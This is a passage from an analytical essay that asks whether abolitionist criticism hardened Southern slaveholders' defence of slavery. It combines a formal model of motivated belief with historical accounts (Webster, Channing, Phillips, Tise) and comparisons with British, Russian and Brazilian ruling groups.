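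Exploitation in this example never rises above 1, its level with no moral pressure, so the most harm critics can do is reverse the reduction that milder pressure had achieved. Real critics could still have this effect, because they seldom address people with no scruples. If the rulers already felt pressure of 0.3 from their own consciences, critics who raised it to 0.5 would increase exploitation from 0.85 to 1. Virginians who called slavery an evil in the 1780s presumably felt some pressure of this kind before any abolitionist wrote to them.

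### What a larger stake does

With pressure at 0.2 and peer influence still at 0.75, the rulers' belief settles at 0.65 when *B* = 1. Doubling the stake to *B* = 2 lowers it to 0.22. With the larger stake, the rulers have more exploitation to feel guilty about, so they gain more from deciding that it is harmless. Pressure also restrains them less, reducing exploitation by only about 2 percent, compared with 13 percent with the smaller stake.

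The reversal in the table occurs whenever *K* is less than *B*². With *B* = 1 and *c* = 2, this requires *w* to be above one-half, but with *B* = 2 it occurs even if *w* is 0. Rabin attributed the reversal to people's influence on one another, but in this example a large enough stake can produce it in a ruler who ignores his peers. The exact threshold depends on the convenient assumption that the cost of self-deception grows with the square of the distance, so it isn't a fact about real rulers.

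*An Economic Model of the Meat Paradox* (Hestermann, Le Yaouanq and Treich, 2019) reaches a related conclusion with a different model. In it, a consumer learns that farm animals suffer badly and can either accept the news or make the psychological effort to suppress it. The people who most enjoy meat are the most likely to suppress it. More guilt makes a consumer more realistic if she is willing to cut back, because she can escape the guilt by eating less. If she would eat nearly as much regardless, more guilt gives her a stronger reason to deny the facts. By this reasoning, criticism should have worked better on a Philadelphia merchant with one house servant than on a planter who got his whole income from enslaved field hands.

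Hestermann and colleagues also find that consumers become more realistic when the price of meat rises, because they eat less and have less to excuse. Lowering *B* has the same effect in the worked example. A tax or boycott that made exploitation less profitable would reduce it directly and make it easier for the exploiters to admit it was wrong.

The evidence that stakes change beliefs is suggestive. Östling used answers from about 101,000 people in 70 countries to questions about what is morally justifiable. His model predicts that richer people will be more tolerant of wrongs that people commit more as they get richer, and less tolerant of wrongs that tempt the poor. As predicted, richer respondents were more tolerant of speeding and prostitution and less tolerant of benefit fraud. The differences were small. Opinion on prostitution differed by 0.6 points on a ten-point scale between the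 lowest and highest income brackets. Self-deception is also not the only possible explanation, since richer people pay more of the taxes that fund benefits and could resent benefit fraud for that reason.

Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, tested in a laboratory how having a stake in the answer affects people's estimates. Participants saw a ball drawn from one of two urns and estimated the chance that it came from Urn X. They did not know which of two sets of urns the computer was using, so the same ball could be evidence for X or against it. In some rounds participants earned more if the urn was X. This raised their estimates by only 1.7 percentage points on average. But about 17 percent of participants tended to pick whichever set best explained the ball and ignore the other, and their estimates rose by 8.4 points. The estimates of those who weighed both sets hardly changed.

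A planter often had to interpret such ambiguous evidence. Quiet slaves might have been contented or afraid. A planter who kept both possibilities in mind could move only slightly toward believing they were contented, while one who settled on a single explanation could convince himself of it completely. However, Qiao's participants were judging a fact about urns with modest payments at stake, and nobody was accusing them of anything.

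### Isolated and clustered rulers

In the worked example, a ruler is clustered if he gives heavy weight to the opinions of people who share his stake. With *B* = 1, *c* = 2 and *w* = 0.75 as before, suppose that two in five of the peers he respects have no stake and never stop believing that exploitation is entirely wrong. Under pressure of 0.5, he and the others with a stake now settle at 0.65 instead of 1. With these numbers, the reversal disappears once a third of his peers never give up that belief. If those people move away or fall silent, the reversal returns. The South's treatment of its dissenters could therefore have changed how the remaining slaveholders responded to criticism, even if nobody had threatened the slaveholders themselves.

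A ruler with no equals can still be clustered in this sense. If a king's courtiers repeat his opinions back to him and he mistakes their agreement for independent judgment, the same equations describe him and a planter living among other planters.

When pressure is very strong, with *m* above *B*, two stable outcomes are possible, and the group's history affects which one it reaches. If everyone believes exploitation is entirely wrong, the guilt outweighs even the first unit of gain, so everyone stops. Nobody then has anything to excuse, so the belief survives. But if everyone already believes exploitation is harmless, the same pressure leaves it at its maximum. Hestermann and colleagues likewise find that identical people with identical information can settle into either collective realism or collective denial. In their model, this is partly because someone whose neighbors have all cut back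 on meat is reminded of the bad news he tried to forget.

These calculations treat all rulers as alike, so only the average opinion matters. *Utilitarian Beliefs in Social Networks* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2021) studies groups whose members differ in how much they care about the truth and how much they enjoy a hateful belief. When information is restricted, the most extreme member's belief alone determines how hateful the group becomes. When people have varied sources, groups settle on different beliefs, and some members adopt a hateful belief only after a neighbor has. A region where people burned antislavery mail was closer to the case of restricted information.

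Bénabou (2013) finds in *Groupthink* that denial spreads when it harms other people and limits itself when it benefits them. A planter who ignores the risk of war makes war more likely for his neighbors, which worsens their prospects and gives them more reason to avoid thinking about the future. The working-paper version adds that denial in hierarchies spreads from leaders to subordinates.

### What the example leaves out

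The worked example includes no punishment, so it cannot describe planters who hid their doubts out of fear. Fear can also help the critics. In the special case where preferences are spread evenly, Nait El Barj and Sautory find that the level of hatred depends only on the practical punishment for holding the hateful belief.

The model also omits third parties. If criticism hardens a thousand rulers but persuades a million outsiders to vote against them, the equations include only the hardening. And the model has no way for members to leave the group, as Birney and the Grimkés left the South.

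Critics also give people information, besides making them feel guilty. A later paper, *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases* (Rabin, 1995), treats morality as a rule that people obey but would like to get around. Someone who enjoys grapes, but would give them up if he knew that the farm workers were exploited, has a reason not to find out. Making more information available to him can worsen his conduct, since he will look only at the parts likely to excuse him. Forcing him to receive it can improve his conduct, and so can getting him to settle on a moral principle before he knows where his interest lies. On this account, a tract on a bookshop shelf could worsen slaveholders' conduct, while one that arrives unasked in the mail could improve it. Asking students about slavery before they inherit slaves might do more than either tract.

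The example has no real passage of time either. Östling points out that if the belief a person ends up with today is his starting point tomorrow, his moral values can wear away gradually. *An Axiomatic Model of Cognitive Dissonance* (Yang, 2025) gives the order of events a larger role. In Yang's example, a worker takes a job at a chemical plant during a slump, thinking there is an even chance that the chemical is poisonous. When the economy recovers, he ought to quit. But working there frightens him, and he calms himself by lowering his estimate of the danger. If that estimate drops below one in three, he stays, even though he has learned nothing new about the chemical. Yang's model covers one person with no peers, but it could also describe an heir who accepts a plantation with misgivings and later turns down a chance to free its slaves.

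### What would test it

A test would need to track people's conduct as well as their private beliefs, because in the rounds described above, conduct improves and then relapses while belief weakens throughout. If public statements hardened but private belief did not, Calhoun's strategic reasons for conceding nothing would explain this better.

The test would also need stakes and peers that vary for reasons unrelated to belief. Östling thinks the ideal test would record moral values before and after an outside change in prices or income, and that an experiment is the most likely way to do this. He cites a 1958 study in which schoolchildren gave their views on cheating before and after a contest that tempted them to cheat. On average, those who cheated became more lenient. An experimenter could extend this design by letting people profit at a charity's expense and varying how much they earn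 and how strongly a message condemns them. The experimenter would then group each person either with others who profit or with people who gain nothing. The model predicts a relapse mainly among highly paid people grouped with one another. Yang shows that an observer can, in principle, infer how strongly people distort their beliefs from the choices they make, so the experimenter would not have to rely entirely on what participants say they think.

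For the South, slave prices could approximate a slaveholder's stake in slavery, and the share of slaveholders among his neighbors could approximate peer influence. Moral pressure is harder to measure because postmasters withheld much of the antislavery mail. Private belief is harder still, since a historian would need letters or diaries by the same slaveholders from before and after 1831, including men in districts the abolitionists barely reached.

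## Did the abolitionists cause the South to harden?

On 7 March 1850 Daniel Webster told the Senate that the abolitionists had made slavery harder to end. He knew many of them and thought most were honest, but he said that their societies had done nothing good in twenty years and that, because of them, the "bonds of the slaves were bound more firmly than before."

Webster's evidence came from Virginia. Delegates there had spoken freely about slavery in 1832, and their speeches had circulated in print, even among Black Virginians. According to Webster, the abolition societies began their work in 1835, and opinion in Virginia then "drew back and shut itself up in its castle." He asked whether anyone in the state could now talk as Thomas Jefferson Randolph and James McDowell had in 1832.

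He was right that Virginia had become less free, since by 1849 a person could go to jail there for denying a master's right to his slaves. But his dates don't fit his argument very well. *The Liberator* first appeared a year before the Virginia debate, and its supporters organized the American Anti-Slavery Society in 1833. Mass mailing was new in 1835, but by then Virginians had already begun to draw back from emancipation. The House declined to act in January 1832, and Dew published his *Review* later that year. Speaking for emancipation also hadn't ruined McDowell, who later became governor.

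Earlier in the same speech, Webster had given a different explanation. He supposed that Southerners had come to see slavery as a "blessing" rather than a "scourge" because cotton plantations had grown so rapidly. He said that opinions follow interests everywhere, and he did not blame the South for it. The two explanations are compatible if cotton changed what Southerners wanted to believe and agitation changed what they let one another say, but Webster never put them together. He was also asking the North and the South to calm down, which gave him a reason to blame agitators.

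### Channing's complaint

The Boston minister William Ellery Channing had made a similar charge within months of the mailings to the South. Channing opposed slavery and wanted the slave states to end it. But in *Slavery* (1835), he called the influence of the abolitionists' campaign on the South "evil without mixture." He said it had "shut every ear and every heart" there and that slaveholders had responded with "deliberate defences of slavery." He thought this especially unfortunate because he believed the slaves' hope of freedom lay chiefly with their masters.

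Channing objected to abolitionist newspapers that portrayed every slaveholder as a monster. He also thought "Immediate Emancipation" was a foolish slogan, because it sounded like a demand to free slaves from all restraint overnight, and thousands of people heard it without ever seeing the explanation. He would have preferred a small society of sober men to the crowds that abolitionist speakers were recruiting. But he rejected the accusation that abolitionists wanted a slave revolt. He pointed out that they had sent their pamphlets to the masters by public mail, which people organizing a revolt would be unlikely to do.

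In his chapter on how slavery should end, Channing advised critics to state their principles calmly and avoid personal abuse. He left the method to the slave states but suggested that each slave have a guardian instead of an owner, work for wages or rent land, and keep his family together, and that the states stop the buying and selling of people. His program was much milder than Garrison's, but it began by asking slaveholders to admit that nobody can rightfully own a human being. That was much further than most of the Virginia House had been willing to go in 1832.

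Channing wrote much closer in time to the events than Webster did, which makes him a better witness to the first reaction. But he could not know whether it would last, and he was watching from Boston. Like Webster, he suspected that money contributed to it. He recalled that people had discussed slavery freely in the years after the Constitution, before "the calculations of commerce" limited speech.

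### The abolitionists' replies

Garrison denied the charge as early as 1831. He wrote in *The Liberator* that his harsh language was not delaying emancipation, that his influence was already doing good, and that posterity would say he was right. The paper was new, so this was mostly a prediction.

In 1836 Garrison turned the accusation on Channing, whose public letter had described most slaveholders as kindly, upright men. According to The Liberator Files, Garrison answered that "a million letters like this" would not free one slave and would instead "rivet his fetters more strongly." Presumably he meant that slaveholders who are told they are good men have no reason to change. That is plausible, but Garrison named no slaveholder whom a polite letter had made more stubborn.

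Wendell Phillips, a Boston lawyer and the movement's best orator, gave the fullest defense of the abolitionists. His *Speech of Wendell Phillips* (1853) answered a writer in the London *Leader* who signed himself "Ion." Ion thought abolitionists should be only as harsh as would help the slave. He recommended Ralph Waldo Emerson's proposal to withhold reproaches and show planters that paying wages was cheaper than owning people.

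Phillips admitted that abolitionists used denunciation and ridicule. He said they were describing a system that sold children away from their mothers, and that any accurate description of it would sound harsh. He also thought that most people were indifferent or selfish and had to be shamed, and that few were honest doubters waiting for a good argument.

But Phillips denied that abolitionists had only shouted. They had examined slavery's place in the Bible and the Constitution, and Theodore Weld had compiled extensive testimony about how slaves lived. After Britain freed its West Indian slaves, abolitionists sent agents to the islands to report on the results. Phillips's long list of books makes it hard to believe that the movement neglected argument.

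Phillips also said that his friends had tried gentler methods first. In 1829 Garrison had visited Boston's leading ministers to ask them to take up the cause. The most influential, Lyman Beecher, said he was already too busy. Phillips added that more moderate opponents of slavery had since deliberately avoided Garrison, but had met the same hostility as soon as they became effective. He concluded that people hated the abolitionists' message rather than the way they delivered it.

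This is a good reply to Channing, but nearly all of Phillips's examples come from the North. They show that Boston ministers and Northern politicians resisted even polite abolitionists, but not how a planter would have responded to them.

Phillips conceded much of Webster's point about the South. He counted startling "the South to madness" as an achievement, because each step slaveholders took in their fury brought them closer to ruin. His examples were the annexation of Texas and the Fugitive Slave Law of 1850, which made it easier for owners to recover people who had escaped to the North. He said that abolitionist zeal had made the South demand this law, and that the law had provoked Harriet Beecher Stowe to write *Uncle Tom's Cabin*.

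Webster and Phillips agreed that agitation had hardened the South but disagreed about whether this was bad. Phillips was willing to accept a harsher South for a time if that would end slavery sooner. He knew that fugitives and their families suffered as a result. A footnote in the printed speech describes the misery that the Fugitive Slave Law had brought to thousands of Black homes, though there he blamed Webster for the law.

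Phillips ended by challenging his critics to explain the previous twenty years if the agitation had been unwise. Slavery had become the main subject of American politics. But Phillips inferred, as Webster had about Virginia, that the abolitionists caused what came after them.

Stowe herself had doubts about the movement's manners, and wrote to Phillips that reformers need not always "present a disagreeable subject in the most disagreeable way possible." She was thinking of Weld, whose antislavery campaign at her father's seminary in Cincinnati had ended with the trustees banning discussion of slavery. Phillips printed her letter with his speech.

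### Cotton, fear, politics and age

Alexander Johnston, who wrote the introduction to Project Gutenberg's *American Eloquence* (1896), developed Webster's economic explanation. He believed that before the cotton gin of 1793, Southern hopes for gradual abolition could still have grown into a plan. Afterward, Southerners came to think that their prosperity depended on slaves growing cotton. Johnston thought the South would have disliked Garrison's program in 1790, but by 1830 saw it as a proposal to destroy its whole economy. If he was right, cotton and criticism hardened the South together, because dependence on cotton made the criticism more threatening.

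The geography fits this account. Abolitionists condemned slaveholders everywhere, but the most defiant replies came from states such as South Carolina and Mississippi, while Kentucky let Cassius Clay campaign against slavery in 1851. Criticism alone can't explain that difference. But the effect of cotton is hard to isolate, because South Carolina and Mississippi also had more slaves than white people, so their leaders had more to fear from a revolt.

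The timing fits an economic explanation less well. Planters had been growing more cotton for forty years before the uproar of 1835. Cotton and slave prices boomed in the mid-1830s, but they fell steeply after the financial panic of 1837 and stayed low for much of the 1840s. Southern leaders did not go back to apologizing for slavery when their slaves were worth less. They may have expected prices to recover, but if the causes were purely economic, we would expect at least some softening.

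White Southerners also feared slave revolts before Garrison, and they long remembered the one in the French colony of Saint-Domingue. Slaves there rose in 1791, and by 1804 they had defeated their masters and founded Haiti. Virginia's 1806 law against newly freed people staying in the state came six years after the authorities discovered a planned revolt near Richmond.

Fear explains harsh laws very well, but it is a weaker explanation of the claim that slavery was a blessing, because a man who fears his slaves has a reason to want fewer of them. Virginians first responded to Turner's revolt by debating emancipation. But Dew's picture of merry, loving slaves must have comforted people who feared another revolt. Fear is also hard to separate from criticism, since David Walker's *Appeal* both condemned slavery and urged slaves to resist.

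Politicians had their own motives. North and South had already fought over Missouri in 1820, eleven years before *The Liberator*. In 1832 South Carolina tried to nullify a federal tariff, claiming that a state could refuse to obey it, but got almost no support from other states. Calhoun, who had led that effort, then saw that opposing the abolitionist petitions could unite Southerners of both parties. It was in his interest to make the abolitionists seem powerful. A protest of 1837, reprinted as *Anti-Slavery Protest*, told slaveholders that the antislavery societies "of themselves are nothing" and that they should worry about the opinion of the civilized world instead. Calhoun's strategy still depended on the abolitionists sending petitions.

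Finally, the people who had called slavery an evil were dying. Jefferson died in 1826 and James Madison in 1836, and an introduction to Calhoun's *Speech on Abolition Petitions* points out that the founding generation was gone by the late 1830s. Their deaths removed the South's most respected doubters but don't explain why the next generation thought differently. George Mason's grandson drafted the Fugitive Slave Act, but Jefferson's grandson proposed emancipation. Dew changed his public tone over a few months in 1832, far too quickly for a change of generations to be the cause.

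### Tise's old arguments

All these explanations assume that Southerners developed a new defense of slavery. The historian Larry Tise disputed this in *Proslavery* (1987). He maintained that the arguments were old and that conservative New Englanders had done much to spread them. Four reviews from Texas Christian University, collected under the title *Proslavery*, describe how he reached his conclusions.

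Tise compared 91 defenses of slavery published between 1701 and 1865 and found that writers used much the same arguments throughout the period, in the North as well as the South. British defenders of West Indian slavery had used these arguments too, including the claim that slavery was a positive good, and Tise thought that Americans had largely borrowed from the British.

He also collected the birthplaces, denominations, colleges and other occupations of 275 clergymen who defended slavery. In Harold Rich's summary, the results suggested that the main influences on these men came from outside the South. Tise traced their outlook to the Federalists, the conservative party of the 1790s, which was strongest in New England. The French Revolution had horrified Federalist ministers and their sons, who believed in rank and order and saw abolitionists as new revolutionaries. Some of these ministers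 moved south and brought their ideas with them.

According to Tise, Southerners themselves were slow to adopt these ideas. In the early 1830s most slaveholders would still have agreed that slavery was an evil, and in 1835 the region had no coherent defense of it. Over the five years after the abolitionists' mailings arrived, Southerners took up the conservative case that Northerners had already prepared.

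The arguments for slavery could be old even if their widespread use was new. A planter in 1820 might have owned a pamphlet that justified slavery from Leviticus and never had reason to quote it. If an abolitionist tract arrived in 1835 and he began quoting Leviticus to his neighbors every week, the arguments would be the same, but far more people would hear them, and from someone who now had a position to defend. Tise's comparison of tracts measures which arguments were available, not how many people used them or how firmly people held them.

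Tise's study is therefore less of a problem for Webster than it first appears. If Tise is right, abolitionists did not cause anyone to invent the proslavery argument, but his dates imply that they were the main reason Southerners embraced it when they did.

Reviewers objected to Tise's broad definition of "proslavery", which covered anyone who wanted to keep slavery for any reason and any argument against interfering with it. Scott Cowin called his definitions self-serving. By this standard, even William Brodnax, who deplored slavery in the Virginia debate, might count as proslavery. Tise was bound to find less change between the necessary-evil and positive-good defenses because he put them in the same category.

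The samples are also small. Heather Yeargan thought 91 tracts too few to cover 164 years, and added that clergymen were far better educated than most people and so can't represent them. Cowin noticed that by the 1830s the typical proslavery writer did resemble the Southerner of the traditional story. Tise partly discounted this by saying that the ideas had come from elsewhere.

Joe Stoltz thought the most glaring weakness of Tise's book was that it never explains why proslavery argument died out in the North. One likely reason is that Northerners had less at stake. A Boston minister who disliked abolitionists usually owned no slaves, so he could drop the argument without losing anything.

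*The Proslavery Argument in the Early Republic, 1790-1830* (Morrison, 1975), a study of speeches, newspapers and pamphlets, found plenty of proslavery argument in the South before Garrison. In 1790 most Southerners accepted slavery quietly or apologized for it. But some were already defending it on biblical, economic, racial and constitutional grounds, and they said more each time somebody attacked it. By 1830 they had a fairly complete defense. This conflicts with Tise's view that Southerners were late to argue for slavery, though both historians agree that the main arguments were older than *The Liberator*.

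Morrison concluded that slavery's defenders in the early republic were "as proslavery as they needed to be." On his account, Southerners after 1830 became louder and more emotional about slavery, but no more committed to it. This is probably true of many of them, since a man may seem relaxed about his property until someone threatens to take it. But it can't be true of everyone, because some Virginians in the 1780s and 1790s objected to slavery strongly enough to free people they could have sold.

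### Guilt, ambition and the many Souths

The view that Tise and Morrison attacked owes a lot to William Sumner Jenkins's *Pro-Slavery Thought in the Old South* (1935). Jenkins described Southerners as moving from mild approval of slavery to unreserved support as the abolitionists attacked it. Many later historians accepted this account and argued about the Southerners' motives.

One group of historians thought Southerners defended slavery out of guilt. Charles Sellers, in *The Travail of Slavery* (1960), argued that slavery clashed with Southerners' own Christianity and love of liberty, and that they defended it so loudly because their consciences troubled them. Ralph Morrow, in *The Proslavery Argument Revisited* (1961), noted that proslavery authors wrote largely for other Southerners, which suggests these authors thought their neighbors needed convincing. Dissonance theory would explain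 both observations. In this view, abolitionists could harden slaveholders by reminding them of a conflict they already felt.

Eugene Genovese disagreed. He saw the slaveholders as a ruling class with its own view of the world, who mostly believed what they said. Gaines Foster reviewed the dispute in *Guilt over Slavery* (1990) and doubted that guilt was widespread. The guilt thesis is difficult to test because its supporters can treat both an admission of doubt and a furious denial as signs of guilt. But a man with a clear conscience might deny the charge just as furiously if he shared Calhoun's dread of concessions.

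Drew Gilpin Faust found a more personal motive for defending slavery. In *A Sacred Circle* (1977), she studied five Southern intellectuals, among them Hammond and Simms, who felt unappreciated in their region. The abolitionists gave them an opportunity to finally be useful to it by defending slavery, and they took it because they were ambitious. Michael Wayne also reconsidered the basis of proslavery ideology in Southern society in *An Old South Morality Play* (1990).

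Other historians have questioned whether "the South" reacted as one region. William Freehling's *Prelude to Civil War* (1966) shows that South Carolina's planters were already anxious about slavery during the tariff fight, three years before the mailings. Lacy Ford's *Deliver Us from Evil* (2009) distinguishes the upper South from the lower. Many white people in Virginia and Maryland hoped to shrink slavery gradually by selling slaves southward and sending free Black people abroad. White people in the cotton states expected to keep slavery, and tried to make it seem more benevolent and to run it more safely. If Ford is right, abolitionists ended the possibility that Virginia would gradually reduce slavery, which South Carolina had never considered doing.

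### What the timing shows

The table sorts some of the changes by when they happened.

| Period | Laws | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Before *The Liberator* | Virginia makes freed people leave (1806). South Carolina restricts manumission (1820). Georgia and Louisiana punish writings that might stir up slaves (1829–30). | Furman's defense from scripture (1823) |
| January 1831 to mid-1835 | Virginia restricts teaching (1831). South Carolina does the same (1834). | Brown's speech and Dew's *Review* (1832) |
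| After the mailings of 1835 | Virginia bars abolition agents (1836) and later punishes anyone who denies masters' rights. South Carolina voids wills that free slaves elsewhere (1841). | Calhoun and Harper (1837), Nott and Fitzhugh (1854) |

Southern legislatures were clearly tightening slavery before a movement for immediate abolition existed to provoke them. Webster was wrong to suggest that restrictions on enslaved people were loose until the abolition societies formed.

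His claim about free speech is better supported. Virginia's 1836 law named the agents of abolition societies as its target, the Charleston mob burned abolitionist mail, and the House adopted its gag rule to deal with abolitionist petitions. The people responsible said why they acted, so we don't have to infer the cause from the dates.

When Brown and Dew began conceding less in their defenses of slavery in 1832, they were answering other white Virginians, who had put a plan for emancipation before the legislature. Garrison's insults had little to do with it. This suggests that slaveholders hardened when they thought someone might take their slaves, regardless of who proposed it or how politely. After 1835, Northern petitions and tracts made that threat seem real across the South.

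Timing cannot show what people privately believed. The 1856 speaker in the Georgia newspaper, who credited agitation with changing Southern minds, may have noticed only a change in what people said at public meetings. Timing also cannot show what would have happened without the abolitionists. Their campaign reached every part of the South at about the same time, so there is no untouched region for comparison. Slaveholders might have reached the same position a few years later in some other quarrel, perhaps over Texas.

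The evidence therefore supports a narrower charge than Webster's. Abolitionists probably made Southern leaders defend slavery sooner, more loudly and with less disagreement among themselves. They probably had much less effect on how determined those leaders were to keep their slaves.

### Whether gentler criticism had been tried

Critics of slavery tried gentler methods for half a century before Garrison. Channing remembered the early abolition societies, which asked for gradual change and seldom called anyone a monster. Their presidents included Benjamin Franklin and John Jay, and they had branches even in Maryland and Virginia. Northern states gradually abolished slavery in those years, and some owners in the upper South freed their slaves. But no state from Delaware southward ended slavery, and the number of enslaved people in the country nearly tripled between 1790 and 1830.

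Mild criticism also provoked angry defenses. When Franklin's society petitioned Congress against slavery in 1790, members from Georgia and South Carolina defended slavery at length. Morrison lists proposals to spend federal money on emancipation and colonization among the events that prompted proslavery arguments before 1830. These proposals were very considerate of slaveholders, since the government would have helped to pay.

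Still, mild critics' failure to end slavery doesn't prove that harsh critics did no harm. In Virginia in 1832, the motion for a law to abolish slavery would have passed if eight delegates had changed sides. If the mailings of 1835 prevented a second debate, they may have ended a real chance of gradual emancipation there, though emancipation under Randolph's plan would have been very slow.

Webster tried a gentler approach in 1850. Northern members of Congress wanted to ban slavery in the land taken from Mexico, a measure known as the Wilmot Proviso. Webster said he would not vote for it in New Mexico. He argued that the dry, mountainous country already made slavery impossible there, so a ban would achieve nothing and Southerners would take it as "a taunt." Congress left the ban out. Few slaves ever lived in the region, much as he had predicted, but according to Project Gutenberg's *American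 Eloquence*, the legislatures of New Mexico and Utah later legalized slavery.

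## Other ruling groups and governments under criticism

The abolitionists' campaign reached every part of the South, so the best comparisons are with other ruling groups. British sugar planters, Russian serf owners, Brazilian slaveholders and the white Southerners of the 1950s all faced moral criticism and had a lot to lose. They differed in who criticized them, whether their doctrine or enforcement hardened, and who could overrule them.

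### British West Indian planters

More than 700,000 enslaved people lived in the British West Indies when Parliament's ban on the slave trade took effect on 1 January 1808. Jamaica alone had more slaves than any British city except London had inhabitants, according to *The West India Interest and the Parliamentary Defence of Slavery, 1823-33* (Taylor, 2020). The planters lived off sugar that slaves grew, so they had about as much at stake as any cotton planter. But their leading critics sat in Parliament, which governed them. As members of the House of Commons, William Wilberforce led the campaign against the slave trade, and Thomas Fowell Buxton later led the campaign against slavery itself.

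Dumas (2012), in *Defending the Slave Trade and Slavery in Britain*, examined the records of every parliamentary debate on the slave trade and slavery between 1783 and 1833. She found that the planters' allies made economic, racial, legal, historical, strategic and religious arguments, and often attacked the abolitionists themselves. In 1788 Lord Penrhyn called it absurd to think that traders would torment people whose health their profits depended on. In 1791 Banastre Tarleton advised the abolitionists to direct their humanity toward the English poor. In 1796 General Richard Smith pointed out that Parliament let the navy force men to serve as sailors because it thought the practice necessary, even though it was, like the slave trade, contrary to justice.

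Penrhyn's argument does not account for captains who could earn more by crowding extra people into their ships, even if some of them died. Henry Dundas made a better argument in 1796, when he said that if Britain left the trade, foreigners would take it over and treat the captives worse. Other nations did go on shipping Africans across the Atlantic for decades after 1807, but the same reasoning would excuse any wrong that a competitor is willing to commit.

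The French Revolution gave the planters' side its most effective material. In April 1793, two months into Britain's war with France, the Earl of Abingdon told the House of Lords that abolition meant "liberty and equality," and that they should look at what those principles had done in Saint-Domingue.

After 1807, the public defense of slavery in Britain moved in the opposite direction from the one in the American South. Dumas distinguishes arguments that slavery was beneficial from arguments that only attacked the abolitionists' plans. Members of Parliament quickly stopped making the first kind once the slave trade was illegal, because they did not want to seem to support an institution with such a bad name. By the 1820s the West India interest (owners, merchants and politicians with money in the colonies) was asking for delay, compensation and "amelioration," which meant treating slaves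 somewhat better. Apart from the request for compensation, this position was close to the necessary-evil defense.

Many abolitionists also favored gradual change in the 1820s, so they and the planters sometimes said much the same thing. Dumas distinguishes them by motive, arguing that the planters wanted money and several more years of forced labor. Motives are hard to prove, but the government's 1824 reforms for Trinidad support her reading. Taylor writes that the planters had drafted these measures themselves and knew they would not make the plantations less productive.

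The planters had some reason to moderate their tone, since they needed the votes of men who owned no slaves. Even in 1793, Bryan Edwards, a planter and politician, told his readers that "the age itself is hourly improving in humanity." Petley quotes the line in *British links and the West Indian proslavery argument* as a sign of changing British feeling. Calhoun made no such concession to the Senate in 1837.

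The West Indian lobby produced some new doctrine, but it was mostly about the empire. Taylor (2014) argues in *Conservative Political Economy and the Problem of Colonial Slavery, 1823–1833* that conservative ideas about binding the colonies to Britain through trade preferences and sea power developed mainly as the lobby's answer to its critics. A member of Parliament could support such preferences without discussing the whipping of enslaved people.

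White colonists were less restrained than their friends in London. Taylor also describes how some threatened to secede from the empire if the government tried to abolish slavery. At the end of 1831, about 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica rose in the Christmas Rebellion. The authorities executed hundreds of them, and white mobs tore down the chapels of missionaries they blamed for the revolt. Enforcement in Jamaica became harsher even as doctrine on slavery was softening in Westminster.

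For most of the 1820s the planters got their way in London too. When Buxton proposed gradual abolition in May 1823, the foreign secretary, George Canning, persuaded the Commons to pass resolutions that promised progress but required almost nothing. Then the Tory party split, and the Whigs took office in 1830. After the rebellion, ministers came to fear that they would lose the Caribbean to civil war if they kept slavery. Parliament also abolished many of the tiny "rotten" boroughs that had elected the planters' allies. Before the election of 1832, immediatists got hundreds of candidates to pledge support for emancipation. The new House had the first antislavery majority in British history, and the Slavery Abolition Act became law within seven months.

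Coleman (2021), in *An exercise in self-flagellation*, complains that Taylor's book on these events is more polemical than historical and hardly analyzes the West India interest. But he is criticizing Taylor's judgments, and the order of events does not depend on them.

Parliament paid the owners £20 million and let them keep their former slaves working as "apprentices" for several years. According to a review of Taylor's book in Australian Book Review, about 3,000 slave owners lived in the United Kingdom at abolition, including around 150 Anglican clergymen and more than a hundred past, present or future members of Parliament. Parliament made slavery illegal and reduced what the planters stood to lose, without requiring them to agree that slavery was wrong.

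### Russian serf owners

Russian nobles owned more than twenty million serfs in the 1850s, about five times the number of slaves in the United States. Serfs were peasants legally bound to a landowner, who in practice could move, punish and often sell them.

In a 1980 article, the historian Peter Kolchin compared Russian nobles' defense of serfdom with the American defense of slavery. According to the summary *Russian & American Defenses of Servitude*, he found that the two groups often argued alike. Both said that laborers were better cared for under masters than they would be if free. Both denied that their system was bondage, or at least that it was severe. Russian nobles even called serfs inferior by nature, though most serfs shared their masters' race and religion. The nobles seldom used scripture, however.

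Before 1800 few people in the United States or Russia wrote in defense of bondage, and some in both countries discussed ending it gradually. After 1830 the American South produced a militant literature defending slavery, but in Russia the idea of free labor kept spreading among the nobles themselves, and no militant movement to defend serfdom ever appeared.

Kolchin gives several reasons for the difference. White Americans saw freed slaves as aliens, but peasants made up four-fifths of Russia's population and could only be thought of as Russians. White Southerners of all classes thought of themselves as equal citizens, and free Black people would threaten that standing. Southerners could also publish, petition and hold meetings, while Russian nobles had no free press and little say in policy. Critics attacked the South as a region, but serfdom wasn't tied to one region. Finally, many Russian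 nobles were absentees who cared more about the income from their estates than about life on them. Kolchin concludes that emancipation threatened Southerners' whole way of life but only the Russian nobles' income.

All of these reasons are plausible, but a comparison of two countries cannot show which ones mattered. Comparison with the British planters helps a little. They also ruled people they regarded as aliens and had a free press, yet their friends in Parliament stopped praising slavery. Racial difference and a free press were therefore not enough to produce a positive-good doctrine there.

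The tsars did not need the nobles' consent. Nicholas I, who ruled from 1825 to 1855, told nobles from Smolensk that he could explain how "a person became a thing" only by cunning on one side and ignorance on the other, according to Russia's Presidential Library. Yet he left serfdom in place for his entire reign, so an all-powerful ruler's disapproval did not free the serfs. His son, Alexander II, argued from danger when he spoke to the Moscow nobles in March 1856, just after losing the Crimean War. "It is better to abolish serfdom from above," he told them, than to wait for it to start abolishing itself from below. The nobles knew he could act without them.

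In his emancipation manifesto of 1861, which Russian Life (1990) prints in translation, Alexander credited the nobility with having "voluntarily renounced" its right to own serfs. Provincial committees of nobles sent in proposals after the tsar had told them that the existing order could not last, so the proposals are poor evidence that the nobles wanted to give up serfdom. The nobles also kept legal title to their land, and peasants had to pay for the plots they received.

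Although the nobles responded mildly, conservative reactions triumphed in both Russia and the American South in the late nineteenth century. *Emancipation* (Kolchin, 2025), Kolchin's later book on both countries, describes these reactions as partly a response to the ambitious reforms that had come with freedom.

### Brazilian slaveholders

Brazil had perhaps two million slaves in the mid-nineteenth century, and its coffee planters depended on them as heavily as Mississippi's cotton planters did. The British were Brazil's most forceful early critics. They had made Brazil promise to stop importing Africans, and when the trade continued, the Royal Navy seized slave ships, some of them inside Brazilian harbors. Brazil suppressed the trade in 1850. Brazilians such as Joaquim Nabuco, a politician from a prominent family, later led a popular movement against slavery itself.

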